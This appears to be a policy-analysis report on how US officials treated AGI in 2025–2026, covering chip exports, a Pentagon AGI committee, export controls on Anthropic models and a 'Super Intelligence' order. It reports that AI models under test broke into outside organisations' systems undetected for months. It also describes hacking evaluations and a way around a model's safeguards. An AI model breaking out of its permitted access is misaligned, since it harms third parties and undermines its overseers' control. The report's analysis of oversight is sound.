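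The finding about China fits other evidence. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* describes members of Congress using the race to argue for coal power, faster permits, mineral refineries and fewer regulations. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the race to argue against chip exports. At a hearing in January 2026, the Republican Blake Moore complained that people kept repeating that America had to win, and asked, "what strategies do we have?"

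### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Congress's most direct response to AGI was the steering committee it created in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, had proposed it in July 2025 in a bill that called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). In the compromise that negotiators from both chambers released on 7 December, it was called the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", though AGI remained in its list of duties. The act doesn't define AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) borrowed a definition from the technology company IBM.

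The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, they must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models to chips modelled on the brain
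- assess what adversaries are doing, including any attempt to build AGI
- study how advanced AI would affect military commanders, and how people could override it
- estimate the money, staff and equipment needed, with measurable goals
- develop defences against an adversary's advanced AI

Congress wrote "advanced or general purpose" AI instead of AGI in the parts about commanders and budgets. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, summarise those duties as covering "advanced AI or AGI". English-speaking analysts can evidently read "general-purpose" as "general intelligence", a confusion that also causes trouble in translations from Chinese.

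Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027. Its members already have demanding jobs and may leave the work to subordinates. By 30 June 2026, nearly three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had done so. The Pentagon didn't have to announce it, so the committee may have been meeting anyway. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027, and Congress set no further deadlines for its last 11 months.

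Another section of the act gives the Pentagon even longer, until January 2028, to finish assessing the major AI systems it already uses. That is about a year after the date Clark had given for powerful AI.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 3 March 2026 to request a briefing within 60 days and suggest questions for the committee's members to study. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), from his office, reproduces the letter. Banks asked whether AI could speed up its own development enough to give one country an enduring lead, whether Chinese leaders were aiming for that, and how the United States would know if they were close. He also asked how China might sabotage American AI development, and what power use, cooling equipment or chip deliveries might reveal a secret Chinese data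 centre.

These questions concern the weakest points in the arguments for racing and for deterrence by sabotage. Banks also avoided Krishnamoorthi's mistake of assuming that China was racing to AGI, and wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

By the three-part test, the committee is clear evidence that some members of Congress took AGI seriously enough to write it into law, since people who think AGI is nonsense would have little reason to create a body that must plan for it. But Congress gave up almost nothing to create the committee. Negotiators on the same act left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia would have lost sales under that measure and had lobbied against it.

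### The sceptics' case after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users who had expected a great leap were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong to predict that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. He argued that the best models instead performed about equally well, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising in different tasks. He thought this was good news because competition would stop any one company from gaining too much power.

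Eric Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu made a different objection in The New York Times that month. They argued that it was uncertain how soon anyone could build AGI, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was distracting Americans from useful things AI could already do. They also argued that China was getting existing AI to more people. Five months earlier, Schmidt had co-written the proposal to use the threat of sabotage to deter rivals from seeking superintelligence. A person can consistently think superintelligence would be dangerous and doubt that it is near, but an official could cite Schmidt in support of either position.

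Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who had both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, took the argument further in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in September. They warned that by chasing superintelligence the United States could lose the more important contest to get AI into its economy, government and armed forces. Their argument resembles Jeffrey Ding's historical case about adoption, but they applied it to decisions officials were making at the time.

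Sacks's argument was the most vulnerable to new evidence, and later gains in capability have weakened it. GPT-5 was a poor basis for predicting a slowdown. It scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' psychological scale, but the last step felt small because users had already seen several intermediate models. Todd later checked forecasts and found that most had been too cautious. METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is roughly what one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

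That is still well short of one company suddenly pulling away from the rest, which is the scenario Sacks was arguing against. Several companies remained near the front, and an acceleration they all share need not give any of them a decisive advantage. Sacks was right that the leading companies were close together in August 2025, but he inferred too much from one release.

Horowitz and Kahn's case has lasted better because it doesn't depend on a slowdown. As models improve, countries gain more from adopting them, so an army that is slow to buy and install software loses more. Its weak point is the assumption that pursuing AGI takes attention away from adoption. Private investors pay for most frontier research in America, and Trump's Action Plan was mostly about adoption and infrastructure. If American agencies were slow to adopt AI, old procurement rules were a likelier cause than too much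 attention to AGI.

### From the H20 to the H200

Decisions about chip sales to China are better evidence of what officials believed than their speeches, because each decision meant giving something up. The H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's revised limits, scored about 2,370 on the Commerce Department's measure, less than half the original threshold of 4,800. But it could read data from its memory faster than the much more powerful H100, so it was good at running trained models. At the June hearing, Torres asked Clark whether ignoring memory speed had been a "fatal flaw" in the controls. Clark replied that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff.

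In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, saying that buyers might use the chips in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia said this could cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and broken commitments. On 14 July, after Jensen Huang had met Trump, the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

Officials gave several reasons for the reversal. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked it to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. He also said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump called the chip obsolete and said Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. None of these reasons concerned AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than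 three weeks after the decision, so disappointment with the model could not have caused it.

Most of the sales did not happen. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the H20, which earned Nvidia only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

On 8 December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, but not its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. He said the policy would support American jobs and taxpayers. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold and nearly seven times as much as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips before export, military users could not have them, and a company could sell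 no more than half as many to China as it had sold in the United States.

Few chips arrived this time either, because Beijing was limiting imports, and shipments were reportedly still "minimal" in July 2026. The low volume is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of Washington's, since American officials had accepted the risk of large sales when they gave permission. Washington tightened its chip policy again in November 2026.

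Meeks told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January that the administration had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". Lutnick himself had tied the H20 decision to magnets, which supports Meeks's claim. There was also a strategic argument for selling. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for technology policy, told Roll Call that officials had to choose between preventing China from developing technologies and getting it to depend on American ones.

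### When does selling chips pay?

The more likely someone thinks early AGI is, the less reason they have to support chip sales to China. Suppose the sales bring the United States a benefit *B*, in revenue and influence, but would harm it by *L* if AGI arrived soon, because the extra chips would strengthen China at the decisive moment. If *p* is the probability of early AGI, the expected gain from selling is *B* − *pL*, which is positive only when *p* is below *B*/*L*.

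The following numbers are invented. With a benefit of $10 billion, the break-even probability depends on the possible loss:

| Loss if AGI arrives soon (invented) | Selling pays only if the probability of early AGI is below |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 20% |
| $200 billion | 5% |
| $2,000 billion | 0.5% |

An official who puts the chance of early AGI at 10% would sell in the first case and refuse in the others. If the loss were $2,000 billion, even an official who puts the chance at 1% should refuse. The decision therefore reflects how officials think AGI would change the balance of power, as well as when they expect it. *L* should include only the harm that these chips would add. If China would be far behind with or without them, the loss is small even if AGI is certain.

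Someone who believes AGI could arrive soon might still sell chips to China. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of this and thinks selling would then lead to a $200 billion loss. Her expected loss is $40 billion, four times the $10 billion benefit of selling, so she should refuse. But she may also think that if she refuses, Chinese companies will switch to Huawei's chips, Huawei will improve faster, and Washington will no longer be able to cut off supplies in a crisis. If that would cost $170 billion should AGI arrive soon, selling adds only $30 billion to the loss. At a 20% chance, the expected additional loss is $6 billion, which is less than the benefit, so she should sell.

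This works only if American chips replace Chinese ones. When Chinese companies want more chips than domestic factories can make, they are likely to use both, and the H200s add to China's total. Chips that have already arrived also keep working after Washington stops selling them, so a cutoff would take time to hurt. And Beijing was limiting imports because it did not want to become dependent on American chips.

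A sceptic might refuse to sell the chips for reasons unrelated to AGI. Suppose the chips would do $12 billion of harm by helping the Chinese armed forces design weapons and process intelligence. Selling then loses $2 billion even if the probability of early AGI is zero. Moolenaar argued for tight controls on military grounds like these, and officials justified the October 2022 rule in the same way. The Brookings commentary argued that opposition to the sales depends on superintelligence being close, but it gave too little weight to people who simply don't want to equip a rival's army.

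Refusing to sell chips is therefore weak evidence that officials believe in AGI. Approving one as strong as the H200 is somewhat better evidence of doubt, because the officials who did so probably didn't think AGI was both near and decisive, unless they were very confident that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. The limit on volume is the only part of the January rule that a believer in AGI might have written, because it restricts how much computing power China gets relative to the United States. But the department also made exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, so it may have set the limit mainly to keep Nvidia's American customers supplied.

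## January–mid-September 2026: stronger models and new security controls

In January 2026, the Commerce Department eased its limits on selling H200 chips to China, and the head of the Pentagon told the armed forces that military AI was a race. Between then and June, Anthropic announced a model that could take over a simulated company network on its own. In June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from using two American AI models. Officials could test the Anthropic model's hacking ability for themselves, and it changed security policy more in these months than any forecast of AGI did.

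### What the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies assumed

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In a memorandum released without its classified annex (Department of War, 2026), he told officials to get the newest commercial models to the troops within 30 days of public release. He also started seven projects, including one for AI agents that help run a battle "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" and another to give the department's three million staff access to leading AI models. Each project had six months to show results to its first users. A new board could waive any requirement that wasn't written into law.

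Hegseth did not mention AGI in the memorandum, although Congress had told his department weeks earlier to plan for it. He thought AI would redefine warfare over the next decade, and he expected military AI to remain a race "for the foreseeable future", which implies that it has no finish line. He wanted to win by adopting new models faster than adversaries do, a goal he shared with people who expect a long race, but he wanted to move as fast as those who expect a short one.

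Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI that doesn't do what its operators intend. That trade-off is tolerable if the AI is software for planning that sometimes gives bad advice, but much harder to accept for someone who thinks AI might soon escape human control. Hegseth may still have planned for AGI in the annex.

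The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that AGI was not a priority. Hegseth wanted models free of company rules that limit lawful military use. Anthropic had been the first company to run frontier models on classified government networks and had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to The Cipher Brief (2026), Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Officials who expected the first country with AGI to dominate would have had a strong reason to keep a leading developer on their side, or to take control of it. They may have thought that no company should have a veto over a tool as powerful as AGI, but they could think the same about ordinary weapons software.

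The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released its annual threat assessment on 18 March. The analysts called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and gave it far more prominence than in 2024 or 2025, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out. They wrote that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal it set in its 2017 plan, but they too did not mention AGI.

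They did write that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", which sounds like the dominance doctrine, but they used the same phrase for quantum computers, which might break today's encryption. They expected early quantum computers, rather than AI, to bring "an extraordinary technological advantage over others". The uses they gave for AI were more familiar, such as helping to choose targets, sifting intelligence and designing weapons.

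The assessment mainly covers the coming year, so analysts who expected AGI around 2030 could have left it out. But Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 fell within that year, and the agencies didn't publicly adopt it.

### What Mythos did in official tests

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected customers, because it considered the model too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. A company that sells AI gains from such claims, so independent tests mattered. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of test.

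In the first test, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the testers estimate would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

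Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but even a 30% rate would be useful to an attacker who can try again. If the attempts were independent, five would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Retrying is harder against a real company, because a failed attempt may alert its defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and the testers had given Mythos access to it. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

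A newer version did better within weeks. By mid-May, it had finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This weakens any claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it also meant that at least two companies could build such a model, which could hardly reassure a government.

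*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable on 16 April at which many attendees worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill people, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Eric Burlison, whom the January survey of Congress had listed as taking AGI seriously, praised a company that used AI in its factories and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

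### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

Officials had meanwhile drafted an executive order to give the government early access to such models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that in an earlier outline, the government asked companies for 90 days' access before public release. It links the administration's change of approach to Mythos.

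Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event. According to the Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the postponement to industry concerns about overregulation. Both explanations could be true, since AI companies had long argued that regulation would make America lose the race.

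On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI systems are "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of the systems' hacking ability and a threshold for this decision. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

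He demanded more of his own agencies, which had 30 days to give priority to defending military and civilian networks. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs; companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose whether to take part. Officials also had to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including the covered models where appropriate. The order relied partly on the Tech Force, a government recruitment programme launched in December, which had hired only ten people by late May.

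Biden's October 2023 order, which Trump had revoked, covered more dangers and required more of companies:

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those the NSA judges to have advanced hacking ability |
| What developers do | Must report training, protection against theft and safety-test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
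| Dangers addressed | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |

Biden's officials could apply their compute threshold before a model was finished. The NSA measures what a model can do, which is a better guide to the danger than compute but requires a model to test. The NSA's threshold also doesn't depend on general ability. A system that did every office job as well as a person would fall outside the order if it was bad at hacking, and a specialised hacking model could qualify even if it could do nothing else.

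The administration also raised the danger of misuse with China. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI best practices, The Cipher Brief reports. The protocol was meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. Both governments face the danger of misuse by such groups even without AGI.

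### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to selected users, but had extra safeguards against uses such as searching for software vulnerabilities. Three days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

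Harvard Law Review says the legal basis for the controls was an "is informed" licence requirement, under which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, officials had often used "is informed" letters to control chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

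It is unclear whether export law applies here. Biden's diffusion framework had controlled models' weights, but Fable's users received only replies to their prompts, so it is debatable whether Anthropic had exported anything. For users inside the United States, officials relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving a foreigner controlled technical knowledge counts as sending it abroad. Tech Policy Press explains that applying this concept here would treat access to an AI model like access to that knowledge.

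The department first eased the ban for a list of approved organisations, letting them and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, it withdrew it for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Users regained access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but his statement doesn't explain what had changed.

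Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. If that was the reason, a ban on foreigners was a poor remedy, because an American criminal could have used the same method. Officials may have chosen it because export law was the quickest tool they had. Trump had declined to create a licensing system in his order of 2 June, but he had left departments' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still require a licence.

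The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may also have contributed to the order. No comparable order against OpenAI is known, although GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. The quick settlement fits either explanation, since the security commitments could have fixed a real weakness or simply given officials a reason to end the dispute.

### How the summer's incidents changed the politics

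In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate open hearings, with the heads of the largest AI companies testifying under oath. They warned that the break-ins might be "the canary in the coal mine" and that similar failures could endanger hospitals and banks, and complained that Anthropic had failed to detect its models' attacks for months (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

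The Democrats also wrote about mass unemployment, but not about AGI. A year earlier, Raja Krishnamoorthi had used *The Matrix* to illustrate a loss of control, but members could now cite the companies' own disclosures. Because the Democrats were in the minority, they could not schedule the hearings themselves.

Republicans were concerned too. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over its agents' break-in, Axios reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incidents, so it is weak evidence of their effect.

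### Company leaders call for a slower pace

In 2025 several company leaders told Washington that America must stay ahead of China. In July 2026 people in the industry addressed the speed of AI development in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He argued for restraint on the basis of the same prospective acceleration that Aschenbrenner had cited in favor of a race.

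Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, the only one it could take alone. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right".

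Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Support for Amodei's essay is therefore a poor measure of how careful a company is.

Amodei and Altman had good reason to be alarmed, because their own models had attacked outsiders and better models might do more damage before anyone noticed. Both men were asking for restraint in an industry that rewards speed. Evaluators inside a company may also see failures that the company would rather hide, which gives the commitment practical value.

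A commercial explanation is also plausible. A leading company could favour a slowdown that applied equally to every company, because it would keep its lead, while a company further behind could favour one that applied only to the most advanced companies, because it could catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI also faced angry politicians, and accepting evaluators voluntarily might help them avoid stricter rules. Neither company's pledge about evaluators obliged it to slow down.

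These motives can coexist, and the public statements don't show which was stronger. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by delaying a profitable model while its rivals went ahead, or by accepting a limit that a regulator could enforce. Meta's delay comes closer to this standard than Altman's and Musk's endorsements do, although Zuckerberg may also have wanted to avoid releasing a faulty product.

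### Expected AGI or existing hacking ability?

By the three-part test, none of the government's measures in these months is strong evidence that belief in AGI changed a decision. Hegseth and the intelligence analysts justified their priorities by citing rivalry and existing uses of AI. Trump did not mention AGI in his order and based its threshold on hacking. The strategy and the order also required little sacrifice. The Cipher Brief reports that Hegseth's strategy came without a matching budget, and developers can ignore the order's request for early access.

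Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did require a sacrifice. The administration deprived Americans as well as foreigners of a leading product and gave customers abroad a reason to doubt American suppliers, even though it had set up a programme to promote AI exports the year before. But the reported concern was a flaw in one model's safeguards. If officials had thought the model itself was close to AGI, and that AGI would be decisive, they probably would not have restored worldwide access after 18 days.

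Forecasts still had some influence. Trump's order covers models that companies are still developing, so officials must have expected more of them to become good at hacking. In March 2025, Anthropic had asked the White House for federal security testing, partly because it expected powerful AI within two years. Officials therefore already had proposals to draw on when Mythos appeared. People who expect AGI can thus shape a policy even if the officials who adopt it are reacting only to what they have seen. Hacking is also one of the skills that a general system would have, so tests for it may give some warning of broader progress.

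Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of development depends much more on an expectation of AGI. Companies could reduce the danger of hacking by restricting access to one model or improving its safeguards. A common pace makes more sense if AI is starting to speed up its own development, because safeguards for the present model might be out of date before anyone had tested the next model. The administration had not adopted the proposal by mid-September, and the voluntary White House accord at the end of September covered companies' internal controls and outside auditors.

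## Late September–December 2026: "Super Intelligence" in American policy

On 22 September 2026, ten days after Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace, Donald Trump urged the United States to stop saying "artificial intelligence". He told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for AI, and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with him. In November his administration tightened its chip controls on China, three days before he and Xi Jinping met and discussed limits on AI.

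### What the order of 29 September changes

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text of Executive Order 14434. Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to change old regulations or contracts, and the term is still "artificial intelligence" in laws passed by Congress.

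Trump justified the new term by saying that today's technology far exceeds what scientists imagined when they named the field 70 years ago. He wrote that its capabilities represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". But for now, he has defined Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. This definition covers film recommendation programs as well as frontier models.

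Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that would reflect the capabilities Trump had described. The adviser had to say whether it should change or replace the existing definition of AI, and which laws Congress would need to amend. It isn't publicly known whether he met the deadline, because he had to send the proposal only to the president.

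On the day of the deadline, Trump complained on social media about a Fox News host who kept saying "artificial". He wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon require the term "Super Intelligence". In October he had called anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

The SEC would have trouble requiring companies to use the term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The rule could also conflict with the SEC's duty to protect investors from misleading claims, because a company that sells simple forecasting software might have to tell them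 that it makes Super Intelligence.

### Does the new name show a belief in AGI?

Trump had a political reason to rename AI. Hindustan Times says he wanted to improve the technology's public image, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump also explained the change in terms of image, telling reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

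Trump did make larger claims, saying that people were calling the technology bigger than the industrial revolution and far bigger than the internet. Taken literally, this exceeds the threshold for "transformative AI". On 20 November he told reporters, "Problem is, it may be too super." He may therefore expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful, but he has not said when, or whether he means machines that outthink people.

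The order itself is almost no evidence that the president expects AGI. It required no real sacrifice, does not mention AGI, and applies to film recommendation systems as much as to frontier models. He could have signed it to make an unpopular industry sound better even if he thought AGI was impossible.

The new name makes official statements harder to interpret because, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*, it was already a term of art. The confusion has already reached the news. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, uses "SI" for AI in general. The article then quotes Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. A few paragraphs later, it quotes Trump calling superintelligence "almost completely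 good", though he and Wang are not talking about the same thing.

The science adviser could reduce the confusion by reserving the term for the most capable models, but agencies would then need another name for ordinary AI, and Trump has told them not to use the familiar one. Until Congress adopts a new definition, a promise to lead the world in Super Intelligence could mean building the first superhuman machine or selling more software. Readers of Chinese policy face a similar problem with *tongyong rengong zhineng*, although that phrase was ambiguous from the start and the English term was fairly clear until Trump changed how it was used.

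### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, which appear to be:

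- internal controls that limit what a model can do
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board

Suppose a company forbids a model in testing to contact outside computers and uses software to block the connection. The internal team tries to get past this control, the auditor examines the team's work, and the board committee asks the managers about anything the auditor found. This is a sensible control to start with, since models under test broke into other organisations' systems over the summer.

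Large companies already have their accounts checked in much the same way. But financial auditors work to detailed standards, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord is voluntary, and there is no agreement yet on what a good audit of a frontier model would involve.

The accord resembles Amodei's September proposal for outside evaluators, although visiting auditors may see less than evaluators who stay on site. The reported commitments do not include the common pace of development he also wanted, which would have been a greater sacrifice for the companies.

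### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
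- Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says they have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. They are also to review how companies and agencies report hacks and other AI incidents, and look for improvements the government could make without new laws.

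All four also have demanding jobs elsewhere. Ferguson's commission is investigating some of the companies he will now consult, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* points out. Their backgrounds could help them ask companies the right questions, but companies and critics may both question their impartiality.

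Trump put American leadership first among the Force's tasks, followed by protecting the public's interests. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". That fits the dominance doctrine, but he did not say what America had to achieve first, and an intelligence chief could say the same about quantum computers or hypersonic missiles. At his confirmation hearing he had called AI both an opportunity and a threat. Clayton's report will be better evidence of what he believes, especially if it separates present hacking risks from the risks of AI that can improve itself.

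### What the companies promised in December

On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies to set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) report these commitments:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |
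| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls, including controls on cyber and biological risks |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards in place for its internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

The controls are meant to detect models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and to work on standards for the audits, so they are due to hire auditors before those standards are settled.

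Officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by American AI companies that could affect the encryption protecting data and communications. The government held that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The discussions suggest that officials now deal with AI as a source of new scientific results as well as hacking tools, though codebreaking research doesn't require AGI either.

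None of the reported commitments includes a penalty or requires a company to stop training a model that fails an audit. They are still easier to check than the September promises, because an outsider can ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor.

### Critics and the administration's answer

Critics doubt that companies competing for a huge market will restrain themselves. Each company chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. A serious finding could delay a product worth billions of dollars, so the company has some reason to keep it quiet.

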